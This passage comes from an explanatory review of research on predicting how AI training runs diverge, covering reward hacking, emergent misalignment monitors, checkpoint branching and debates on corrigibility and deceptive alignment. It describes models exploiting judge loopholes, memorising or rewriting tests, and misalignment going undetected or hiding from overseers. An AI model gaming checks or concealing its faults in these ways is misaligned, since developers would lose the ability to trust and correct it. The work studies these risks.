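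An average rate also doesn't show which hacks will spread. In a second version of the task, models could pass by memorising the example tests shown in the prompt. Among the programs that passed only those examples, ordinary mistakes were common and clear memorisation was rare, but memorisation eventually dominated. SimHack's learned numbers rank prompts by how much their hacks spread to other prompts. An answer to the top-ranked prompt returned fixed results for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else.

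Very rare exploits are hard even to measure. The research group EleutherAI steered a model towards exploits and corrected mathematically for the steering, but its early estimates of the exploit rate were still 100 to 100,000 times too low.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose between prompt orders. They designed several by hand and trained real models on the four with promising predictions. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders: random, easy prompts first, hack-prone prompts first and hack-prone prompts last. The share of honest correct solutions before hacking began was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. Part of the delay reflects a weak comparison, since the easy-first order led to hacking sooner than many others. The researchers suggest this happens because that order leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when few correct answers compete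 with hacks for reward.

The chosen orders nearly doubled the time to hacking but did not prevent it. SimHack also works only where developers already know the loophole, have a detector for it, and have reference runs on the same pool of prompts, so it can't predict exploits that nobody has seen.

The results do not show two attractors either. A successful hack in these environments always earns the full reward, so the growth equation predicts that every run will eventually hack, and the spread of onsets shows only how much the timing varies. Researchers could look for a second attractor by simulating much longer runs and checking whether some stay honest. They could then test the prediction with real training, since the fitted rules may fail beyond the length of the reference runs.

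### Which loophole a model exploits first

Developers who know several flaws in a reward may want to know which to fix first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics with another language model as judge. The judge compares each answer with a reference solution, but sometimes accepts an empty answer such as "{" or "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured how often the judge accepts it and how often the starting model produces it. With 256 answers per training step, they calculated

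exposure = 256 × share of answers with the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts,

which is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern should earn per step at the start.

The original model produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They changed which pattern had which share from seed to seed. They dated the start of an exploit to a lasting rise of five percentage points. An exploit appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern to take off had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest production rate in two.

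In a stricter test, the researchers planted only two patterns at a time, choosing pairs in which the pattern with higher exposure was weaker on one of the two factors. They recorded their predictions before training. The table shows the result from one seed for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim that an "advanced" analysis confirms the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
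| 1 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Both seeds in each pair led to the same first exploit. In the main runs, use of an exploit rose sharply after a few hundred undeserved rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before this happened. The fitted curve gives about 138 steps at an exposure of 2 and 68 at an exposure of 4.

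Exposure alone doesn't determine whether an exploit takes off, because the value of a reward depends on its rivals. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted one gets a score of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

On hard problems, vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of answers, which gives each accepted answer a value of about 1.9. On easy problems, they accepted about 64%, which gives a value of 0.7. All the exploits arose on hard problems. The same effect explains a wrong prediction in a further test, where the researchers blocked one pattern and predicted which one would replace it. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, barely more than the 26% for the model's answers overall, so the pattern gave almost no advantage.

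A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, a judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited with all three seeds, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited with one.

In pair 1, the run in the table kept its first exploit to the end. In the run with the other seed, the claim about theorems began to increase rapidly 20 steps after the first exploit and had replaced it by step 300. The two runs used the same recipe and ended in different behaviours, but this need not mean there are two attractors. The judge accepts the claim about theorems more often, so the claim would probably have taken over in the first run too if the model had still been producing it. Briefly adding examples of the claim to that run's training would test this.

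Lyu and colleagues tested one small model with planted habits, so larger models with natural habits may behave differently. *Countdown-Code* also suggests that earlier training affects which hack a model uses. A seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on some hacks before reinforcement learning always rewrote the checker, while a three-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target number. The difference in model size could also explain why the hacks differed.

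### Forecasting misalignment from the training data

In supervised fine-tuning, a forecaster can read the examples before training starts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions from 17 models, 32 data sets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set makes one kind of failure significantly more common, and whether the increase is larger than the one from harmless fine-tuning. They measured each kind of failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each of which has one misaligned option.

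The forecaster starts with a language model that samples the data set and writes a short report on its flaws. A second model scores how coherently the data push towards each kind of failure. A logistic regression then combines four numbers: the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often this failure emerged in other fine-tuning runs, and how often the target model already shows it.

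The test used 426 questions about the five most capable models and data sets that the regression had not seen. The main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
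| A language model fine-tuned for this forecasting task | 0.68 |
| Leading models that also see how weaker models turned out | 0.72–0.76 |
| Regression on the four numbers | 0.80 |

On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the regression was right 69.7% of the time. Its average squared error was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for always predicting the overall rate of 22%. Reading the data helped less than one might expect, since the AUROC was still 0.74 without either score from the reports, mostly because some failures are much more common than others.

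The multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect measure of behaviour. Removing the examples that the method flagged usually reduced misaligned choices, but the benefit was unclear in open-ended conversations.

The benchmark's main weakness for studying split outcomes is that it records only one yes-or-no result for each combination of model, data set and failure. A forecast of 50% might mean that the data set causes the failure in half of all runs, or that the forecaster doesn't know whether it causes the failure. Chen and colleagues attribute about 60% of the variation in outcomes to the kind of failure, the data set and the model taken separately. The remaining 40% includes any effect of the seed, along with effects specific to one pairing of model and data set. Repeating the fine-tuning with 20 seeds for each combination with a forecast near 50% would show which ones produce split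 outcomes.

### What independent runs have in common

Earlier training runs can be used to forecast a new one only if different runs have something in common. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) measures how much they have in common in mathematics. It compares 18 post-trained versions of two small base models on up to 1,532 competition problems, and most of the versions come from different research groups. It focuses on problems the base model rarely solves and records how much each version's success rate improved on each problem.

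Independent runs tended to improve on the same problems. This shared pattern accounted for 28% of the variance in a single run's gains with one base model and 36% with the other. Sampling noise accounted for 5% and 7%, and the remaining variance, about 67% and 57%, was specific to the run.

Duan also reports a "noise ceiling" of about 0.9, which sounds like much closer agreement but describes the average of several runs. If runs share 36% of their variance, the shared part makes up

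8 × 0.36 / (1 + 7 × 0.36) = 82%

of the variance in an average over eight runs, because the parts specific to each run partly cancel. A perfect forecast of the shared pattern would then have a correlation of √0.82, or 0.9, with that average. It would do much worse on any one run.

The shared pattern depends on the starting model. On problems that both base models sometimes solved, the two models' average gains correlated at only 0.25. Refusals in the 150 safety-trained models similarly depended mainly on the pretraining run. The best predictor of a new post-trained version's gains was the gains of an existing version of the same base model. These correlated with the gains of a run from another group at an average of 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other. A combination of all the signals available before any post-training reached only 0.33 and 0.17.

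These runs differed in data and algorithm as well as seed, so runs of a single recipe probably share more. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs that started from the same checkpoint but differed in task order and sampled answers. They solved 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of a set of machine-learning tasks. Three runs is a small sample, but the reward measures task success, so training pushes every run in the same direction. In Mendi and Bent's experiments, the reward did not push the use of reasoning in a particular direction, and even the sign of the effect differed across three seeds.

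Such drift produces a split only if each behaviour earns more reward than the other once it is established. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes a possible case in an ice hockey video game. The researchers ran training 20 times, each time teaching an agent to score goals from new random weights. Nine runs settled on a snapshot and 11 on a backhand shot, all from similar positions. But the researchers classified each run by its most common shot, so runs that mixed the two shots in continuously varying proportions would also have appeared as two groups.

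Even if the two groups are real, 20 runs allow only a rough forecast of the next one, because those runs are compatible with a true share of backhand runs anywhere from 32% to 77%.

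## Finding out early in a run where it is heading

A forecast made before training gives only the odds of each outcome for a recipe. During a run, developers can also examine checkpoints, the copies of the model saved at intermediate steps, to see whether the odds for that run have shifted. The most direct way is to finish the run several times from a checkpoint, which takes a lot of compute. Signals from the model's weights, internal activity and training curves take less. Researchers have mostly tested these signals on runs with different data or settings, which is a different problem from telling apart runs of one recipe that differ only in random seed.

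### Branching from a checkpoint

Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint of a run's complete state at some step, makes ten copies, and trains each to the end with a new seed. The copies differ only in what comes after that step, such as the order of the remaining data and the sampled answers. The checkpoint's commitment probability is the share of such continuations that end in a given behaviour. If eight of the ten copies end up hacking, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 49% to 94% (by Wilson's formula, which suits small samples). Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take about 60 copies.

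Repeating the procedure at successive checkpoints shows when the outcome was settled. The table gives invented results for a run of 300 steps.

| Branching step | Copies that end up hacking | 95% interval | Cost in complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 10 | 17–69% | 10 |
| 50 | 5 of 10 | 24–76% | 8.3 |
| 100 | 8 of 10 | 49–94% | 6.7 |
| 150 | 10 of 10 | 72–100% | 5 |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 72–100% | 3.3 |

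The outcome of this run probably settled somewhere between steps 50 and 150. The rise from five copies to ten is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03), but the rise from eight to ten could easily be chance. Showing that a commitment probability is above 95% would take 59 copies that all end the same way. The five rows together used as much compute as 33 complete runs.

Averaged over many runs of one recipe, the commitment probability stays the same throughout training. If 40% of runs end up hacking, the average is 40% at every step. Every run starts at 40%, and by the end 40% of the runs are at 100% and the rest are at zero. How far individual runs have moved from 40% by a given step limits how well any other signal at that step can predict their outcomes. If half of the runs are at 20% at step 100 and the other half are at 60%, even the best possible prediction from the checkpoint will be wrong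 for 30% of them.

A run's outcome can be settled without being an attractor. Every run is settled at its last step, and it settles sooner if its updates shrink to zero, whether or not anything holds the behaviour in place. A late transition can also look like a fork, because copies of one checkpoint will split if only some of them reach the start of the transition before training stops. Training the copies for longer would reveal this, since the commitment probability would then rise towards 100% at every checkpoint.

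The count also requires a clear line between the two behaviours. In Feng and colleagues' most extreme branching test, the copies' rates of admitting failure varied so widely that the commitment probability would have depended on where one drew that line.

### How early networks settle

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced an earlier form of branching, called instability analysis, for image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the barrier between the two finished networks as a rise in error, and called the original network stable if the rise was below two percentage points.

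When copied at the start of training, all but the smallest network were unstable, and averaging the weights of two copies gave a network with an error as high as random guessing. Two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, became stable after 1.5% and 3% of training, while two trained on the much larger ImageNet took 16% and 20%. Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could by itself explain why they were stable. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the CIFAR-10 copies for the full length no matter when they branched, and the results barely changed.

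Later experiments by Kwok and colleagues show how large a change training can withstand at each stage. In a small image classifier, a change that reliably separated the copies when made at the first step had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the network's initial random weights to produce a barrier between the copies.

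These experiments compare weights, but two models in the same loss basin can still behave differently. Two copies are also too few to estimate a commitment probability. If the true odds are 80–20, both copies will end in the same behaviour 68% of the time. Post-training starts from a pretrained model, well past the sensitive first steps, but in Feng and colleagues' experiments a habit could still vary widely after the halfway point.

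Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement late branching removes. They trained small language models that process text one byte at a time, branched them at several points, and compared the branches' predictions with those of fully independent runs. Their measure of disagreement was the improvement in loss from pooling the models' predictions. If the models branch at step b of T, the share of the disagreement that disappears is roughly

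0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Branching after 1% of training removes 11% of the disagreement, and branching halfway removes 63%. The formula can't hold at the end of training (b = T), where it gives an 86% reduction even though copies with no training left can't disagree at all. Over the tested range, the models' predictions settled gradually, with no single deciding step.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest using late branches to estimate the spread between independent seeds with less compute. This could work for an average spread, but not for a split between clusters. Once a run is bound for one cluster, all its branches end there, and no correction factor can recover the cluster they miss. Branches that train only low-rank adapters show even less of the variation. When the researchers branched at 62.5% of training and trained only adapters, the copies disagreed two to four times less than copies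 that trained all their weights.

### Activations during harmful fine-tuning

Branching takes too much compute for routine use, so researchers have looked for signals in a single run. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a signal from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they instructed the original model either to show the trait or to do the opposite, and took the average difference in activations as the trait's direction.

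During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A regression fitted to earlier runs of the same model on other data sets then predicted the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three new data sets and three seeds for each combination. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 had a true rate above 6%. The table compares the monitor with several alternatives.

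| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Movement along a single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The monitor detects misalignment well but rarely gives advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misalignment rate passed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. With checkpoints ten steps apart, the average lead was 0.4 steps. To predict a change, a signal must differ between runs that still behave alike but later diverge.

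The test also gives little evidence about whether the monitor can tell a good run from a bad run when they differ only in seed. All 24 runs on two of the data sets became dangerous, and all 12 on the third stayed safe, so the three seeds of each recipe always had the same outcome.

Detection at onset can still be useful, because a developer can go back to the previous checkpoint. As Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping experiments showed, that checkpoint may already have learned most of the task, but it may also have some hidden misalignment. The monitor also doesn't need sampled answers or a second model to grade them, so developers can run it at every checkpoint and run the full behavioural test only when it raises an alarm.

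Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the monitor responds to harm rather than to any change in the activations by training models on dangerous and on harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In one model, the harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but the predicted misalignment was 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

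The monitor did much worse outside the conditions it was calibrated for. With the threshold set on low-rank adapters, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers trained all the weights. The version in the table missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16% after being refitted on that model's own runs. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

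### Signals in the weights

Developers could read a warning directly from the weights, without running any prompts. If m is the weight change that turned an earlier copy of the model misaligned, and Δ is the change so far in the current run, their cosine similarity measures how closely the run is following the same path:

cos(Δ, m) = Δ·m / (|Δ| |m|).

This works only if different routes to misalignment change the weights in similar ways. Li and colleagues' comparison of activations gives some reason to doubt this, since the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had almost nothing in common. Low similarity might mean the run is safe, or that it is becoming misaligned in an unfamiliar way.

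Another proposed early sign is a sudden turn in the path of the weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of emergent misalignment. At each point in training, Rao and colleagues compared the change in the weights over the previous five updates with the change over the next five. They found a sharp turn around step 200 of the first round of risky training, but it did not coincide with a change in behaviour. In later rounds the path wavered throughout, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. Gradient norms, which measure how strongly each batch pushes on the weights, were no better a guide. They were lower on safe data than on risky data, so they partly reflected which data the model was training on. Since a turn can only be measured five updates after it happens, it would give little advance warning even if it were reliable. These results come from a single model.

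### Shortcut directions and the return of hacking

*From Rebound to Remedy* describes a similar activation signal for reward hacking. The researchers wrote 80 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the speaker took an illegitimate shortcut, none of them about programming. They used 60 pairs to find a "shortcut" direction in the original model and the other 20 to check it. When models later learned to rewrite their own tests, a randomly chosen hacking answer scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time. Directions for unrelated qualities, such as wordiness, did little better than chance.

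The average shortcut score rose along with the hacking rate, and the researchers report no lead time, so this signal, too, has been shown only to detect hacking, not predict it. Prediction would be especially useful here because the models temporarily returned to solving tasks honestly, which makes the current hacking rate a misleading guide to later behaviour.

The success rate of honest solving during that retreat may be a better predictor. The researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10. Both models returned to hacking sooner when the limit was lower. On easier problems, the model that solved more of them never returned to hacking, while the weaker one did. The rate of honest success can therefore help predict later hacking. But these comparisons are again between recipes. On the harder problems, all five seeds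 of each model returned to hacking, so there was no difference in outcome between seeds to predict.

### Training curves

Most developers already log the loss and the reward, so a forecast that used only these would need no extra measurements. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, tested this on 23,788 15-epoch runs of small image classifiers. After every epoch they recorded the loss, the training accuracy, how consistently the gradients pointed in one direction, and how much the weights had grown. They also counted the network's inactive units once, early in training.

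A predictor given the first five epochs and the run's settings explained between 92% and 99% of the variance in final accuracy, depending on the network and the data. For one network, it explained about 94% after a single epoch. The gradient and weight measurements improved on the loss and accuracy curves in every case, but sometimes by less than one percentage point of variance explained. Including the settings helped more, reducing the average error for one network from about 7.5 points of accuracy to 4.

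Naik and colleagues varied the learning rate and other settings from run to run, and never deliberately repeated a configuration with a new seed. Their predictor mainly recognises settings that work badly. They did have some accidental repeats, because 200 runs appeared in two exports of the data. Forty pairs matched exactly. The other 160 had different measurements, which the researchers attribute to rounding on the graphics processors. The mismatches were concentrated near the boundary between success and failure, where small differences should matter most. The researchers discarded one export as redundant, but these pairs were the study's closest thing to a test of how chance affects a run.

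In post-training, the logged curves may not reflect the behaviour at all. In the runs of Feng and colleagues, for example, the reward would have been a poor guide to how often a model admitted failure. Even measuring the right behaviour may not help early on, since two of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs looked alike at first and ended differently. Juneja and colleagues suggest looking for clusters in the loss surface between early checkpoints, but this remains untested as a way to predict how a run will end.

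### Boundaries too intricate to locate

A better measurement helps only if the boundary between outcomes is simple enough. In the double well, the separator is a single point. With the bell curve of starting points used earlier, knowing each start to within 0.01 leaves about 1.5% of runs in doubt, and knowing it to within 0.001 leaves 0.15%. In general, if ε is the uncertainty in the starting state, the share of runs in doubt often shrinks as

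f(ε) ∝ ε^φ,

where φ is called the uncertainty exponent. In the double well it is 1, so ten times the precision removes nine tenths of the doubt.

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that neural networks can have exponents close to zero. In a network with only four weights, they found φ = 0.08. At that value, knowing the starting point ten times more precisely removes only 17% of the uncertainty about the destination, and halving the uncertainty takes nearly 6,000 times the precision. This is because the basins of attraction are riddled, meaning that arbitrarily close to every starting point that leads to one destination are others that lead elsewhere.

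In a larger image classifier trained with half its labels scrambled, the exponent was indistinguishable from zero across ten orders of magnitude. Changing the starting weights by the smallest amount the computer can represent altered where the run ended in about 48% of pairs, so no practical measurement of those weights could have predicted the outcome.

Whether this matters for behaviour depends on what counts as a destination. Ly and Gong defined it by which neurons in the last hidden layer had shrunk to nothing, and one map of about 65,000 starting points contained 1,772 destinations. Yet pairs of networks from nearly identical starts disagreed on only about 2.9% of inputs. Many intricately mixed basins could therefore belong to one behavioural attractor, and the boundary between two behaviours could be much simpler than the boundaries between these destinations. But the 2.9% did not shrink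 as the starts moved closer together, so better measurement could not remove some of the disagreement. Smaller learning rates made outcomes reproducible in most of the settings they tested, but worsened training performance.

Branching still works when basins are riddled, because it estimates the odds of each outcome and does not require predicting individual runs. A checkpoint surrounded by an even mixture of two basins has a commitment probability near 50%.

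### Matching checkpoints with different futures

A signal fitted to old runs is reliable only if checkpoints with similar readings have similar futures. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, tested this with a small transformer that learned modular addition. Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps, restored it, and compared the test loss with that of an undisturbed copy. Truong did this three times per checkpoint, each time with a different data order that both copies shared.

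After 500 steps, 93% of the relevant variation in the response came from differences between checkpoints and 7% from chance in the continuations. A checkpoint's reaction to a disturbance is therefore repeatable over a short horizon. But the checkpoints' share fell to 59% after 1,000 steps and 53% after 2,000, as the effects of chance built up. In this model, forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach, even with complete knowledge of the checkpoint.

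Truong then summarised each checkpoint with 15 measurements of its weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, these helped predict which checkpoints would react more strongly than usual. Truong also used them to find pairs of checkpoints from different runs that would react alike. Adding the 15 measurements to the loss and overall weight size seemed to improve the matches by 16%, but a placebo that shuffled the new information between runs did at least as well in 30 of 100 trials.

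So a measurement can track the course of one run without meaning the same thing in another. The test could reliably detect only signals nearly eight times as strong as the one in the real measurements, so it would have missed a weak effect. It also covered only one task and one kind of disturbance. For post-training, the lesson is to check a warning signal on seeds that were not used to calibrate it, and to compare it with the loss and the current behaviour, which may already contain most of the information.

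### Stopping, restarting or continuing

Suppose 30% of a recipe's runs turn out bad, and an early test catches 80% of those without ever stopping a good run. Out of 100 runs, the developer keeps 70 good ones and six bad ones, so about 8% of accepted runs are still bad. If the test missed those six because of noise, such as from using too few prompts, repeating it independently would reduce the share to about 1.7%. If the misses have a common cause, such as a kind of misbehaviour absent from the calibration data, the same six runs will pass again.

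The result also depends heavily on how often the recipe goes wrong.

| Bad runs before the test | Bad runs among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 90% | 64% |

Restarting a flagged run usually takes less computing per good model than finishing it. Suppose the test comes 30% of the way through a run and also flags a tenth of the good runs. Of 100 runs, 31 are flagged, and seven of those are good. Finishing the flagged runs would take about 3.1 complete runs' worth of computing for each good model, whereas starting afresh would take about 1.4. Finishing the unflagged runs would take only about 0.8.

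Going back to an earlier checkpoint makes sense only if its odds are better than those of a fresh start. In the invented example, the estimate was 50% at step 50 and 40% at the beginning, so returning to step 50 would save 50 steps and gain nothing else. Measuring those odds by branching takes more compute than several new runs. Branching is therefore better suited to calibrating a low-compute signal for a recipe that developers will use many times than to rescuing one run.

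Restarting with a new seed helps only if different seeds lead to different outcomes. If hacking is the recipe's only attractor, the runs that have not yet hacked are just slower to get there, and they may start hacking too with more training. In that case, the recipe has to change. Restarting can also discard slow but useful progress, as it did in the tool-switching puzzles.

Developers can instead continue the run and act on the signal. *From Rebound to Remedy* reduced the reward for answers with a high shortcut score, which cut hacking from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in another. Such a penalty selects among answers much as an early test selects among runs. The remaining hacks are more likely to have low shortcut scores, so developers need a separate test to find them.

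## Whether alignment has a basin of attraction

The claim that alignment has a basin of attraction can mean either of two things. The first is that further training returns a nearly aligned model to aligned behaviour, because the data and the reward push it back. The second is that a nearly aligned AI system would want its remaining faults corrected and would help people correct them, so its own choices would bring it closer to alignment.

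The training claim and the agent claim could each hold without the other. Training can push a model away from aligned behaviour whatever the model would prefer, as when narrowly misaligned models reverted to general misalignment. It can also keep a model's behaviour stable even if the model has no preferences about its own future. A pulse experiment would test the training claim. To test the agent claim, researchers would have to plant a fault in a capable system and see whether the system reports it and helps remove it.

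### Systems that want to be corrected

The best-known argument for the agent claim is Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). It uses "corrigible" in a broad sense, for an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right system, fix its mistakes and stay in control of it.

The argument starts with an agent that acts on what its overseer wants now rather than on long-term goals of its own. Overseers want to be able to correct the agent and switch it off, so the agent lets them. This doesn't require an accurate model of human values. Christiano argues that it is easier to predict that people object to being misled than to work out how to mislead them, and that a smarter agent will be better at this prediction.

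A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share its overseer's goals, whereas most agents would prefer successors that share their own goals and would pass on any errors in them. Even if the corrigible agent's idea of its overseer's goals is slightly wrong, it knows that the overseer would want the idea improved. Errors should therefore shrink, and a neighbourhood of imperfect agents would move towards the same place.

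As a hypothetical example, suppose a system's error is 40 on some scale, each generation removes 30% of the error, and each generation's new abilities add six points. The error falls to 34, then to about 30, and eventually settles at 20, where the amount removed equals the amount added. If systems with an error above 50 stop cooperating, 50 is the separator and everything below it is the basin. A system can therefore start out imperfect and still improve, though it never becomes perfect.

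Christiano calls the argument a simplification and concedes that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility. Designers would have to make sure that their likely errors do not cause such changes. The argument also does not cover an agent that cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values. If their values differ slightly, the agent has a reason to resist correction, and the two become adversaries. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) considers whether human values might also have a broad basin.

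Roger Dearnaley extends the claim to any goals close enough to aligned. His *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* contrasts living things, which evolution shaped to serve themselves, with constructed agents, which someone designed for a purpose. He argues that misalignment in a constructed agent is a design flaw and ought to be corrected. A follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, adds that a sufficiently capable agent with good intentions could work this out, or be persuaded of it, and would then start learning what people value.

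The weak point in the argument is the word "ought". An agent that already cares mostly about its makers' interests has a reason to fix the flaw, but one that cares more about its own survival can follow the same reasoning, agree that its makers would call it flawed, and conclude that it should hide the flaw. There is a boundary somewhere between these two agents, and the argument does not establish where. Dearnaley thinks it would take a really bad mistake to start on the wrong side. A reader commenting on *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* asked whether most human projects might involve a mistake that bad on the first try.

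### Faults that nobody can see

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that capabilities have a basin of attraction and alignment does not. Almost any pressure to succeed will correct an agent's false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions and failed tasks. That pressure alone will not correct the agent's goals, because it can predict and plan well even if they are wrong.

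Christiano's argument partly answers this, because what an overseer would object to is a matter of fact, and a more capable agent will judge it correctly more often. But the agent claim also requires the agent to want what the overseer wants, and greater capability does not automatically make it do so.

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, makes a different objection. In practice, the basin consists of engineers repeatedly testing the system and fixing the faults they find, with the system's help. Gillen compares this to building a cargo ship that can only be tested on a lake. The engineers will soon fix every leak that appears there, but more tests on the lake can't find the faults that would appear only in a storm at sea, after ten years of rust. For an AI system, the storm corresponds to the point at which it has done a great deal of research,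 improved itself and thought hard about its own aims.

Machine learning makes this worse because the easiest fix is to train against the bad behaviour, which removes the evidence of a problem but may leave its cause in place. A willing system helps less than one might hope, because it also has to guess how it will change under conditions it has not yet met.

In the invented example, suppose that neither the system nor its developers can detect one of the six points of error added in each generation. The detectable error settles at about 17, but the undetectable error grows by one point per generation and takes the total past 50 in the 34th. For most of that time, every available measurement would have shown a stable system well inside its basin.

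Readers of Gillen's post asked why the system couldn't run into a problem and report it before the problem changed its aims. Gillen accepted that this could happen but thought most such changes in aims would be quick, because a person who sees that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. One reader pointed out that people often lose their religion in stages, with doubts along the way that others could notice. The speed matters because a gradual change would give a corrigible system time to report the problem.

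Gillen argues that failure is almost certain by listing faults that every available test could miss. Gillen acknowledges that the list depends on guesses about how future systems will work, so the claim that failure is almost certain is much less secure than the claim that tests could miss some faults.

### Drift past a fixed detector

A related worry is that undetected misalignment, rather than alignment, is the attractor. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider AI systems that keep changing after deployment, for example through long-term memory. Developers correct the systems they catch misbehaving, but those that become misaligned without being caught stay that way. Their share can therefore only grow, much as bad runs accumulate among those that pass an imperfect early test.

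Suppose that at each step an aligned system has a 0.1% chance of becoming misaligned without being detected. About 10% of systems would be misaligned after 100 steps, and 63% after 1,000. A detector that misses a tenth as many cases would cut the 1,000-step figure to 10%, but nearly all systems would still become misaligned eventually.

In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues with 10,000 agents, the decline was much slower, roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents differed in how quickly they tended to drift. Most of the fast-drifting agents were caught early, and their replacements resembled the survivors, so the population became steadily more stable. But when slow-drifting agents were rare at the start, much more misalignment went uncaught before the rate levelled off.

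Their second model shows how training an AI against a detector can make the detector unreliable. Simplified a little, the detector's reading is the AI's true alignment plus a bias, up to a maximum of 1. Occasional random nudges lower the alignment. When the reading drops, gradient descent raises the alignment and the bias equally, because raising either one restores the reading. If a nudge lowers alignment by 0.02, the correction adds 0.01 to the alignment and 0.01 to the bias. After 50 nudges, the true alignment has fallen from 1 to 0.5, but the detector still reads 1. The AI stays aligned if the model also assumes that biasing the detector does enough damage to the AI's other abilities.

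A model stays in undetected misalignment because no force acts on it, though a better detector would create one. This state is not an attractor in the sense used for the double well, because nothing pulls a model back to it after a disturbance.

Drift would favour hidden misalignment in a real network only if covertly misaligned models far outnumbered aligned ones at a similar loss, a low-loss path joined the two groups, and training wandered towards the larger one. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these conditions. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on neutral instructions and saw little drift, while in GPT-4o-mini misalignment rose and then fell. They guess that the drift hypothesis is wrong, or that drift is real but too slow to matter.

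### Hidden goals and path dependence

Hidden faults pose the same difficulty for the training claim. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares it with two other kinds of model that would also behave perfectly in training. One has the intended goal, and the other aims to find out what its developers intend and then do it. No test of behaviour during training can tell the three apart, so which one developers get depends on what training tends to favour.

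In one of the two cases Hubinger considers, high path dependence, similar training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each learned first. Early on, a model picks up rough stand-ins for the intended goal. For example, an agent trained to collect a coin that always lies at the right edge of the screen may just learn to go right. If harder training makes these stand-ins match the intended goal before the model understands that it is in training, it has nothing to gain from deception and stays aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because a model gains more from understanding the world than from perfecting a stand-in that already works most of the time.

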